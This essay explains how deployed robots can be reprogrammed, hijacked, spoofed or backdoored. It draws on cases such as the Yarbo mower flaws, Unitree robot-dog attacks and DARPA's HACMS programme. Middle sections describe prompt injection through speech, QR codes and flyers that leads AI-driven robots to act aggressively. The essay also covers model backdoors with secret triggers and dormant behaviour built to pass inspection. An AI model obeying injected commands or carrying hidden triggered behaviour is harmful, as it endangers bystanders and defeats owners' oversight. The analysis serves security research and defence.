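# How hacked robots can be reprogrammed, and why autonomous machines are harder to watch

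## What it means to reprogram a deployed robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software to work out what to do, and moves. Manufacturers update the software in many robots already in use over the internet to correct errors and add features, and an attacker may be able to change it too. Worry about such attacks rests on three claims. The first is that an attacker can install new behaviour in a robot already in use and hide it until a chosen moment. The second is that people take longer to notice the change in a robot that works by itself than in one that a person controls remotely. The third is that the damage could be much larger if one method of attack is used on many robots or shared among attackers.

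The definition of reprogramming matters because people call a robot "hacked" when a stranger has copied its video feed, taken over its steering or altered its software. A repair for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

### A lawnmower with a shared password

In May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published a list of flaws in Yarbo's robot lawnmowers. He had taken control of mowers remotely from Germany and, in a demonstration, nearly run over an editor of the news site The Verge in the United States. The OECD's public database of AI incidents lists the case as *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). Most of the terms needed to discuss robot security can be explained using this case.

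A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. Yarbo's mowers had several, and the simplest was a shared password. Each mower is in effect a small Linux computer, and all of them had the same root password, TechSpot reported. Anyone with root access has full control of the operating system and can read any file, run any program and replace any part of the software. The shared password was a vulnerability from the day the first mower shipped, whether or not anyone knew of it. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, such as Makris's method of driving someone else's mower.

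A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and a company's first response to a reported flaw may not include one. Yarbo (2026) confirmed that the core findings were accurate. It switched off the remote diagnostic connections through which outsiders could reach the machines and reset the root passwords, a step it described as temporary. Many machines still shared one secret, a design weakness that Yarbo addressed in later updates. It first retired the old root credentials that had worked across the whole fleet (a group of robots that share software, a maker's cloud service or an operator). It then gave each mower its own certificate and, according to the company, limited users to commands for devices that they own or have permission to use.

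Owners could not have made this repair alone. TechSpot noted that if an owner changed the password or deleted the hidden entrance, the next firmware update undid the change. For many robots, nobody has published a repair. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that in the group's first count, 127 of the 255 entries specific to robots, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

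### The layers that decide what a robot does

When a robot mower approaches a ball on the grass, its camera takes an image. A learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, marks the ball as an obstacle, and a planner picks a path around it. The motor controller turns that path into wheel speeds. All of this runs on the firmware, the software that the maker installs on the machine, including the operating system. The owner may also send instructions from a phone through the maker's cloud service, and occasional updates replace some or all of the mower's software. An attacker can target any of these layers and will gain something different from each.

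Sensors come with settings that turn raw readings into distances and positions. An attacker who altered those settings could make every obstacle seem a metre farther away than it is, and the planner would steer into one while working as designed. An attacker can also influence this layer without altering any software, by controlling what the robot sees or hears. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz did this to a small robotic car using prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an AI model will take them in and treat them as commands. The attack worked in both good and bad light.

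Changing a robot's learned model changes how the robot interprets what it senses. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese report from June 2026, describes a robot dog that the security firm VicOne had trained to respond to pictures. The dog took up a fighting stance when shown a boxer and made a heart sign when shown a smiling woman. It had learned both responses in training, so anyone able to retrain or replace the model could reverse them, or add one that nobody else knows about. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on computer scientists who planted such a hidden response, a backdoor triggered by a secret code word.

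An attacker who reaches the planning software may not need to write a new behaviour. BT6, a team of security researchers, examined the firmware of the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree, and found a built-in skill named "attack_people" and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. These details come from Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian trade-press account of the team's work. The skill's name is weak evidence of what it does. The obstacle-avoidance command matters more because it means software can turn off a protection that bystanders rely on.

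Motor controllers turn commands into force, and they are a natural place to limit a robot's speed and strength. If an attacker can change those limits, the robot can be dangerous even when the layers above are working properly. Outsiders can get this far into Unitree's humanoid G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two vulnerabilities that give separate routes to root access, one of which starts over Bluetooth. The researcher Olivier Laflamme, who published the Bluetooth route, gained control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, without a password and without pairing a device. Unitree has since closed a gap in its cloud service and issued new firmware. That firmware reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The Yarbo mowers had a related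 weakness. Makris could restart a unit even while its owner was using the emergency shutdown, so the stop button depended at least partly on software that a stranger could override.

An attacker who wanted lasting control of a robot would change its firmware, which includes the programs that start the machine and restore it after a fault. Changes there can survive the owner's attempts to restore clean software. BT6 reported that it could affect the part of the Go2's storage that the robot uses for a factory reset. An owner who reset the robot to remove tampering would then be reinstalling from a copy that the attacker had been able to reach.

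An attacker who exploits a robot's cloud service can gain a great deal of control without changing any program on the robot. Cloud servers typically determine who may command each robot. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, and he extracted the digital token that proved the vacuum was his. DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Shark's vacuums had a similar fault that posed a greater risk to their software. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, described how an attacker could use a certificate from one machine to run commands with root access on others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Shark's maker fixed the fault on its own servers within days of that article, so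 owners had nothing to install.

New firmware reaches a robot through its update channel. Whoever controls that channel can rewrite every layer on the machine, and the robot will accept the result as legitimate. BT6 found weaknesses in the Go2's wireless update process that would let an attacker substitute messages. Repairs arrive through the same channel, which leaves owners with an awkward choice. Yarbo told customers they could keep their mowers offline if they were worried, but would have to connect them to receive the security update.

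### Who is in control, and when

A person continuously directs a teleoperated robot's movements from a distance. An autonomous robot chooses its own actions for long stretches, while a person sets goals or occasionally steps in. These terms describe how a machine is used more than what kind of machine it is. A Yarbo mower cuts grass by itself, but Makris drove one by hand. Azdoufal's vacuum cleaned on its own until he decided to steer it for fun.

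Military writers and engineers make finer distinctions based on a person's place in the control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the robot cannot take a given action until someone approves it. With a person *on* the loop, the robot acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a person *out* of the loop, the robot acts and nobody can stop it in time. The labels fit single functions better than whole robots, because a drone may follow its route by itself and still need a human decision before it fires. Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked* quotes Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with automated machines, as saying in 2015 that drone operators had to make such decisions because artificial intelligence was "not up to that level". The technology has improved a good deal since then, so her reason is weaker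 now.

These arrangements matter for security because a person in or on the loop is a safeguard only while the link to the robot works and the right person controls it. Flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, undermined both conditions. An attacker with a modified app could join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut the operator off and stop them from regaining control. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, which published the advisory on these flaws, knew of no fix.

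Autonomy removes some of this exposure but adds other risks. Many robots in public shows run on remote control, but VicOne's robot dog ran on a trained model. The firm's chief executive said that switching off the remote does not protect a robot if someone can manipulate its model. VicOne sells robot security and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Autonomy also gives people less reason to watch a robot. A robot's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without human attention, and a robot with a long neglect time is useful because nobody has to watch it.

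### Two tests for reprogramming

From here on, "reprogramming" means an unauthorised change to the software, settings or learned model that controls what a robot does. The change must persist after the attacker disconnects from the robot.

Authority over a robot belongs to the owner or operator, who is entitled to decide what it does, and to the maker as far as the owner has agreed. A stranger who breaks in clearly has none. Azdoufal had the right to change how his own vacuum took orders, but no right to anything on the other 7,000. Authority is harder to settle when the owner and maker disagree. Yarbo's mowers had a mechanism that monitored certain files and restored them if they disappeared, including parts of the remote-access system that an owner might have removed on purpose. Yarbo said this protected against accidental deletion, and conceded that it could damage trust. An owner who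 had deleted those files would reasonably say that the company was changing their property without authorisation. But no attacker was involved and the mechanism restored the product as sold, so the episode is better treated as a dispute about consent that also created a vulnerability.

The second test is whether the robot remains changed after the attacker is cut off. Makris lost control of a mower when his connection to it ended, but the vulnerabilities he found would have allowed lasting changes. According to the technical advisory *CVE-2026-7413*, named after the flaw's number in a public register of vulnerabilities, someone with root access through the hidden entrance could install components that survive reboots and firmware updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) adds that the entrance itself survived a factory reset and that owners had no setting to disable it. Root access therefore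 makes it possible to reprogram a robot, but a report that someone obtained it does not establish that they changed anything.

Changes to a robot also vary in how long they last. Some exist only in its working memory and disappear when it restarts, but they still count as reprogramming because they persist after the attacker has gone. Others survive a restart but not a factory reset. The most persistent survive both, and only new firmware from a clean source removes them. An ordinary owner can do less about a change the deeper it is in the system.

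Three other kinds of attack can produce the same visible misbehaviour as reprogramming.

| Attack | What the attacker does | The robot's own software | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out a signal that the robot needs, such as its radio link | Unaltered; it lacks information or orders | The noise stops |
| Spoofing | Feeds the robot false signals | Unaltered; it acts wrongly on bad input | The false signals stop, or the robot checks them against another source |
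| Hijacking | Takes over live control | Usually unaltered; it obeys the wrong person | The attacker's connection ends |
| Reprogramming | Makes a lasting, unauthorised change to software, settings or a learned model | Altered | Someone finds the change and removes it |

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz makes a similar distinction in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015). He warns that outsiders could change the behaviour of autonomous weapons "or hijack them", and he treats complete hijacking as the most frightening outcome. But hijacking may not be the worse of the two, because a hijacker has to stay connected, and an operator who notices can try to break the link. Breaking the link does not undo reprogramming, and it may deprive the owner of the quickest way to send a repair. A reprogrammed robot can also behave normally for months if the change takes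 effect only after a trigger, such as a date or a place.

A real attack can fit more than one row of the table. Another flaw in the Vision 60 let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in, and from there watch the cameras, steer the robot and change its sensors. Steering the robot would be hijacking, while changing a sensor setting would be reprogramming if the change stayed in place after the intruder left.

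### Applying the tests to disputed cases

Militants in Iraq intercepted and recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones, a practice that became public in 2009. Klincewicz describes the drones as "regularly hacked" and cites the case as a reason for pessimism about military computer security. The failure was serious, since people who can see what a drone sees have a better chance of avoiding it. But the militants were only eavesdropping. They did not change anything on the aircraft, steer it or feed it false data, so the case does not fit any row of the table. It is evidence that outsiders could read one of the drone's links, but it leaves open whether they could have sent commands.

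Klincewicz writes that no one knows how an American RQ-170 stealth drone was lost in 2011, and that deliberate hacking by a foreign intelligence service is one possibility. If the aircraft simply malfunctioned, there was no attack. If someone drowned out its signals and supplied a false position, they jammed and spoofed it. If someone took over its controls, they hijacked it. It was reprogrammed only if someone had changed its software beforehand. Since the known facts don't show which of these happened, the RQ-170 should not count as an example of any of them.

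False GPS signals are better documented. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, told the 2015 conference at which Cummings also spoke that the US Department of Homeland Security and college students had both changed a drone's GPS location with relative ease. Singer gave this as a simple example of gaining access to a weapon's software and making it act against its operator's wishes. But sending a false signal, known as spoofing, requires no access to the software, because the navigation program receives a wrong position and steers correctly for that position. The effect stops when the signal stops. Spoofing could become reprogramming if the drone stored the false position as a lasting setting, such as the home point it returns to when it loses contact. Singer also gave a more extreme example of something that might happen, "recoding all American systems as Chinese systems".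 That would pass both tests, because the weapons would go on misidentifying their targets after the attacker had left.

At Black Hat USA, a security conference, in August 2026, BT6 showed that it could make a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively using only what the robot picked up through its ordinary camera and microphone. The team stole no passwords, did not break into the controller and changed no firmware. Two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model made the robot's decisions. In one experiment, the microphone picked up phrases spoken nearby. These entered the model's context, the running record it uses to work out its next step, and the model could then select a more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's conduct before, during and after the signal. In another experiment, a printed QR code carried an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. VicOne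 got a similar result with a conference flyer that had words about fighting and hostility in large bold type. When its researchers laid the flyer over a picture of a smiling woman, the robot dog raised its fists instead of making a heart sign.

None of this is reprogramming. The closest term is spoofing, because the software is unaltered but acts wrongly on what it receives. The term fits only loosely, since a false GPS signal misstates a fact and an order to jump on someone does not. The order works because the model fails to separate information about the world from instructions it should follow. Patching one program may not fix that, and BT6 itself attributes the problem to how such robots are built.

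One of BT6's findings is a hard case for the second test. Among the failures Antipov lists is a robot that ignores, delays or reinterprets its operator's later commands because of context it took in earlier. The attacker may have left by then, so the effect can outlast the contact. This still isn't reprogramming, because the context is temporary and the software, settings and model are unchanged. Clearing the context should restore the robot. But if a robot saved such an instruction to permanent memory and consulted it every day, the instruction would function as a setting. Planting it without permission would be reprogramming, even if the attacker did it by talking.

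Speech can also be the first step of a conventional break-in. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, the speakers used a single spoken or typed sentence to get past the restrictions on a Unitree humanoid robot's onboard language model, and from there gained root access. Root access lets an attacker make lasting changes, which distinguishes this result from BT6's spoken attack on a Unitree robot. BT6 also found flaws in the Go2 that would let an attacker run programs on it over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a local network, which could allow reprogramming by more familiar means.

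Tampering with a learned model before the robot goes on sale passes both tests, even though nobody breaks into a robot in use. The change is already in the model, so it doesn't need a connection to last. An employee or supplier who alters the model without the maker's knowledge clearly has no authority to do so. If the maker itself hides a behaviour that buyers would have refused, the change is still unauthorised because the buyers never agreed to it. Scientists built the backdoor in DeGeurin's report as a demonstration, but it would count if it reached a customer's robot. Yarbo's hidden entrance was also in the product from the start, but it is a vulnerability because it didn't change how the mower behaved until someone used it.

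Tampering before a robot is sold can be harder to detect than a later break-in. An owner who suspects a break-in can compare the robot's software with the maker's official copy. But if the tampering happened before the maker produced that copy, both versions will contain the same changes, and the comparison won't reveal them.

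## Whether more capable robots must be easier to break into

A robot that makes more decisions for itself needs more software. If software becomes easier to attack as it grows, every gain in capability makes the robot less secure, and better engineering could only reduce this effect. Klincewicz made this argument in 2015 about autonomous weapons, but most of its steps apply to any autonomous robot.

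### The argument from complexity

Klincewicz was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who held that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers because they do not suffer battle fatigue or decide to ignore orders. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that would check each use of force against the laws of war and block whatever they forbid. If it worked, armies might even have a duty to replace soldiers with robots. Klincewicz grants that engineers may one day build such a weapon. He argues that deploying it would still be wrong:

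1. A weapon can act ethically on its own only if it can tell what matters in a situation, and software that can do so will be enormously complex.
2. The more complex a program is, the more bugs it is likely to have.
3. Outsiders can exploit some of those bugs to change what the weapon does or to take it over.
4. No defence will keep out determined attackers, so someone will hack these weapons if armies deploy them.
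5. The harm from hacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of weapons that always follow orders.

He concludes that armies should never deploy such weapons, even if someone develops them.

The claim about ethical weapons rests on the frame problem, which is how a machine can pick out the few facts relevant to its task from countless others. Klincewicz illustrates it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a robot that must fetch a battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its engineers build a successor that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still deducing that the walls will keep their colour when the bomb goes off. Another version is still identifying facts it can ignore when the bomb destroys it too. A weapon deciding whether to fire near a hospital faces a much harder version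 of this task. Klincewicz expects any solution to need many search routines, each for one kind of situation, plus more software to recognise people and objects.

That was a reasonable forecast in 2015, but Klincewicz says in a note that he does not explicitly consider machine learning. Many robots now recognise objects and choose actions with learned models, whose complexity lies mostly in numbers set during training rather than in instructions a programmer wrote. Findings about program size and bug counts therefore don't apply directly to these models, but the models have other weaknesses. In a 2018 white paper on military AI, the digital-rights group EFF noted that markings on an object can make a model mistake it for something else, and that attackers can do this without seeing inside the model. EFF also restated Klincewicz's main point, that military technology becomes easier to hack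 as AI makes it more complex. Capable robots do need complicated software, but some of the resulting weaknesses are not bugs in Klincewicz's sense.

### Bugs that an attacker can reach

Most engineers would agree that complex programs have more bugs. Klincewicz cites research that found a strong correlation between complexity and the number of bugs. His examples of harmful bugs include ones that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket and caused fatal accidents with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. His main example of a bug that attackers can use is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside too little memory for incoming data and the excess spills into places where the computer may treat it as commands.

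But an outsider can exploit a bug only if they can send input that reaches it. Two equally complex programs can differ greatly in how many ways they accept outside input, and that depends on design choices that have little to do with intelligence.

As cars gained features, they also gained ways for attackers to get in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a typical car of the mid-2010s had between 30 and 100 small computers. It also describes experiments in 2010 and 2011 in which a team under Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found that a car's internal networks were all connected. Anyone who reached one network could replace the software on every computer in the car, including those that controlled the brakes. The team got in without touching the car, through a repair shop's diagnostic computer, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, the phone connection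 to a monitoring service and the CD player. But a CD player doesn't need a connection to the brakes, so the manufacturer could have kept the player and left out the connection.

The weaknesses that researchers find in robots today are mostly cruder than a buffer overflow. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI system to help examine three consumer products. The most sophisticated, a lawnmower that runs a full Linux system and maps the garden with a laser scanner, had 9 flaws. A powered exoskeleton, worn on the legs to help with walking, had 12. A window cleaner built around a small Bluetooth chip had 17. If complexity were the main cause of flaws, the mower should have had the most and the window cleaner the fewest. Three products are too few to settle the matter, and the number of flaws is a poor guide to their severity. The mower had the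 fewest, but they gave access to every other connected mower of the same make.

The kinds of flaw are better evidence than the number of flaws. The mower offered full control through a maintenance connection that had no password, a flaw that has nothing to do with how capable the robot is. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted commands from any Bluetooth device in range, and those commands could switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass. One of the paper's co-authors described these failures as "the complete absence of a security boundary" in *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article for IOActive, a security firm that tests robots. IOActive had found the same kinds of weakness in 2017, when it examined more than a dozen robots and reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities.

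The Robotic Hacking Community's database shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The group assessed 1,134 records of publicly disclosed weaknesses, using data up to mid-November 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit the weaknesses in 897 of these records, or 79%, over a network or from nearby, and that only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything.

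These are shares of disclosed weaknesses, so they do not mean that 79% of robots are open to remote attack. The larger total also includes drones and AI software. Weaknesses that nobody has found or reported are missing. Half of the robot records lack a confirmed fix, but makers may have repaired some of those flaws without announcing it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to seek entries in the main public register of vulnerabilities for any of the flaws they found, so a count based on that register would miss them all. The database also has commercial ties, since the security firm VicOne helped to build it. According to CTFtime, a listing site for hacking competitions, researchers from VicOne's laboratory run the group's Robotic Hacking Village. The published figures still show where known weaknesses lie, but they do not compare complex robots with simple ones.

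### Cutting the robot off

If a bug is dangerous only when an outsider can reach it, one solution is to build a weapon that takes no messages after launch. Klincewicz accepts that such a weapon would be difficult or even impossible to hijack, but he objects that it couldn't adapt when the situation changes, which would limit it to stable settings such as open desert or water. It would also take people out of the decision to fire. If it then killed innocent people even though everyone involved had acted in good faith and within the law, he doubts that anyone could say who was responsible.

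Both objections are reasons not to want the isolated weapon, to be weighed against its benefits, but neither is a reason to think that someone would hack it. A commander still decides to launch the weapon, which partly answers the worry about responsibility. Klincewicz compares the weapon to an artillery shell, and an artillery crew is responsible for where its shells land even though nobody can call one back. But a shell doesn't select its own target, so the comparison fails on the most important point.

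Complete isolation is rare. Klincewicz notes that an autonomous weapon would probably still need GPS or something like it, which an attacker could spoof. Fisher and colleagues note that people often plug USB sticks into supposedly isolated computers to update them. A more practical design leaves the robot connected but makes it ignore nearly everything it receives, and limits the damage if something gets through.

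### What DARPA's attack team could not do

Klincewicz predicts that someone will hack these weapons because he thinks attackers can break into any system and get around any safety protocol. The best evidence against him comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2012 and that was already under way when he wrote. Its aim was to build vehicle software using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a stated property. A proof covers every situation the program might meet, provided that its assumptions hold, whereas testing covers only a sample.

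DARPA hired professional attackers and gave them six weeks with each unmodified vehicle, its documents and its source code. Fisher and colleagues report serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The attackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved three properties. The new system was memory-safe, which rules out the buffer overflows in Klincewicz's example. It would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. Any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually take effect at the motors, although the proof could not guarantee that a message would get through jamming. The attackers had another six weeks and the full source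 code, but they could not get in by radio. DARPA barred physical attacks because remote ones are easier to carry out against many machines at once.

The next test is more relevant to complex robots because the researchers deliberately included unverified software. They added a second computer that ran a camera application on ordinary Linux, along with the verified code for communicating with the ground. Both ran on top of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its designers had proved that it behaved exactly as specified. seL4 kept Linux in a partition, a walled-off share of the computer, and DARPA gave the attackers root access inside that partition.

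The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. According to *HACMS*, DARPA's own account, they failed again when they later attacked the helicopter in the air with two test pilots on board.

The attackers began with full control of the Linux partition, so they didn't need to find a bug in it, yet they got no further. This is strong evidence that a bug in complex software need not eventually give an attacker the whole machine.

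The attackers' own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less triumphant than DARPA's account, which says that nobody has yet hacked the system. The report credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but it also lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end. Some came from specifications that did not capture what people wanted. The attackers found a way to make one aircraft leave its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a permitted area. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. The radio links had weaknesses that DARPA had decided early on not to address. Engineers who were not experts in the new tools could also overestimate the guarantees they had.

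The two accounts are compatible if DARPA means a takeover of the aircraft and Draper Laboratory is counting every remaining flaw across all the vehicles. The difference may not matter to a bystander, because a vehicle whose software perfectly matches a bad specification can still hit someone.

Proving software correct also took a lot of work when people did most of it by hand. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its team spent two person-years designing and writing it, another eleven proving it correct, and nine more improving the tools. They recommended verifying only the parts that the security of everything else depends on. DARPA has since applied the methods to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes plans to try related software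 on armed drones.

For Klincewicz's purposes, the biggest gap in the HACMS test is that the researchers left the camera software unverified. Losing that software did not affect the flight, but on an autonomous weapon, the software that interprets camera images helps decide whom to shoot. An attacker confined to that partition might be unable to steer the weapon but still able to choose its victims. Verified software around the partition could keep the weapon inside an area or stop it from firing without a valid order, but it could not establish that the person in the image is a combatant. The HACMS test therefore shows that complex software can be contained, but not how far anyone can trust that software.

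### Two demands in the Pentagon's policy

The same distinction helps with a conflict that Klincewicz sees in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. Under one clause of the 2012 version, weapons should be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements" or to unauthorised people gaining control. Under another, they should have "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance". Klincewicz thinks that only software that solves the frame problem could be robust enough to satisfy the first clause, but that such software would be complex enough to be hackable, so the weapon would fail to satisfy the second.

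The conflict is weaker than he suggests. The clause on tampering calls for protective measures but doesn't guarantee that they will always work, while he takes it to mean that weapons should be "un-hackable". The directive's stated aim was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", according to a passage the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the policy came out. The same passage lists coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, so its drafters evidently expected some of both.

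Preventing unintended attacks doesn't always require cleverer software either. The final version of the HACMS geofence was a monitor that overrode the aircraft's other behaviour, and the researchers could prove it correct without proving anything about the camera. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a disloyal mechanic loading malicious software nor a camera with such software already installed could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone. Limiting what a weapon may do can reduce both accidents and hacking. But it also makes the weapon less capable, and the geofence violation in Draper Laboratory's report shows that the limit has to be specified correctly.

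Klincewicz quotes an older version of the policy. As of March 2026, the latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the 2023 changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. AGORA's policy database entry, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, summarises the directive as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to act in unintended ways. That requirement is hard to meet if a weapon is sealed off from all communication. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again. In July, Just Security, a law and policy site, described that revision as still pending.

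### AI systems that look for flaws

Robots used to have some protection because finding their weaknesses took human skill, but AI is eroding that protection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their AI system, called CAI, access to each of the three consumer robots and told it only the product's name. CAI looked for connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working exploits where it could. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's live servers. The tests uncovered 38 vulnerabilities in about seven hours, and the team rated 30 of them critical or high in severity.

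The paper's abstract says this would previously have taken months of specialised research, but the team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same robots. That makes CAI about five times as fast, though the team says its timings were not controlled measurements. An outside human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. The paper also argues that anyone with such tools can now attack robots, but the people guiding CAI were robot security specialists, so the experiment didn't test what a beginner could do. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and a product for defending robots, so the company benefits if customers accept the paper's conclusions.

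Still, even a fivefold saving matters, and both attackers and manufacturers can benefit from it. But an attacker can use a flaw straight away, while a manufacturer has to accept the report, write a patch and get it onto machines in people's homes. The exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, told the researchers it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". After its 2017 study, IOActive heard back from four of six manufacturers, and two of them promised repairs that never came. Unitree did better with the Bluetooth flaws in its humanoid, closing the gap in its cloud service before the details became public.

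Outside robotics, repairs often come faster. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a December 2026 test in which the AI company Anthropic used its Claude models to search existing software for flaws. The models found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints, along with new flaws in a security chip design and in Apple's macOS, both since patched. The robot database suggests a similar difference, since its records on AI software listed confirmed fixes far more often than its records on robots.

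For robots already on sale, using AI to find flaws probably helps attackers more than defenders at present, because flaws are found faster than manufacturers repair them. This is a judgement about opportunity, since neither the paper nor IOActive's article documents a criminal using AI to break into a robot. The reverse could be true for robots still in development, because the manufacturer has the source code and can run the same tools before anyone else has the product. A missing password is also easy to fix at that stage.

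Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would go further and have defensive AI agents detect attacks, write patches and install them in real time. That would shorten the wait for repairs, but it would also add a complex program with permission to rewrite the robot's software, the sort of target that worries Klincewicz.

### Recorded misuse and the weighing of harms

Most of the evidence about hacked robots comes from demonstrations in which researchers attack machines they own or have permission to test. HACMS is one example. Another is the ransomware that IOActive showed in 2018 on two SoftBank robots, NAO and Pepper. The ransomware, which no criminal had used, disrupted the robots' work and disabled their factory reset.

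In the clearest recorded case of malicious use, strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes in 2024, steered them around and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers. This was hijacking, since the intruders controlled the robots live and nothing indicates that they made lasting changes to the software. In the same year, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated at the DEF CON conference that an attacker could take over Ecovacs robots through Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note. The demonstration is not evidence that the intruders used this method.

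While examining the lawnmower manufacturer's server, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. They do not say who was using it, and it could have been an intruder, another researcher or someone working for the company. The list of confirmed attacks may be short partly because people seldom look for such traces.

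The scarcity of recorded attacks matters for the last step of Klincewicz's argument, that the harm from hacked weapons would outweigh the benefit of obedient ones. He concedes in a note that he assumes this and that it needs a more rigorous, quantitative defence. That would require estimating how often attackers would succeed, how much harm a hacked weapon would do before someone stopped it, and how many unlawful killings by soldiers the weapons would prevent. The Ecovacs case is little help with these estimates, because a government at war has far stronger reasons and far more resources to break into an enemy's weapons than a prankster has to break into a vacuum cleaner.

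The comparison also depends on what the autonomous weapon would replace. Klincewicz compares hacked weapons with soldiers who break the rules, but armies already use remotely piloted drones, which attackers can also target. If an autonomous weapon would replace a drone, the relevant risk is the risk that autonomy adds.

Klincewicz's best defence is probably that one hack could affect many weapons at once, whereas soldiers who disobey the rules usually do so one person or one unit at a time. EFF warns that an attacker who can seize one weapon may be able to seize all those that share its software. Even if successful attacks were very rare, a single one could then cancel out the benefits of many years of lawful conduct. How likely that is depends on how many weapons share the flaw and how soon somebody notices that one of them has changed.

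## Changed software that waits before it acts

An attacker can alter a machine's software so that the new behaviour stays hidden until a particular condition holds. This is called latent behaviour, and it has four parts: the change to the software, a dormant period in which the machine works normally, a trigger that ends this period, and an effect. Suppose someone alters a warehouse robot in March so that, from 1 December, it will ignore people in its path. The robot carries boxes safely until then, so an owner who tests it in June finds nothing wrong.

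An ordinary bug can look like latent behaviour from outside. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose its main electrical power if its generator control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a counter in their software would overflow. The delay was as regular as a time trigger, but nobody intended it. Latent behaviour is deliberate, and the best evidence of intent is usually in the code. For example, a list of a competitor's workshops is much less likely to be a mistake than a counter overflow, which programmers often forget can happen.

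Slow damage is also easy to confuse with latent behaviour. If an attacker slightly raises a robot arm's speed limit, the motors may not fail for a year, but the altered software acts from the first day. Anyone who measured the arm's speed during that year could have detected the change.

### Why an attacker would wait

If a hacked robot misbehaves immediately, its owner and maker find out while most other robots of the same kind are still unaltered. A change that stays dormant gives the attacker time to reach more of them. It is also more likely to pass inspection, because buyers and regulators test a machine for days or weeks, while owners use it for years.

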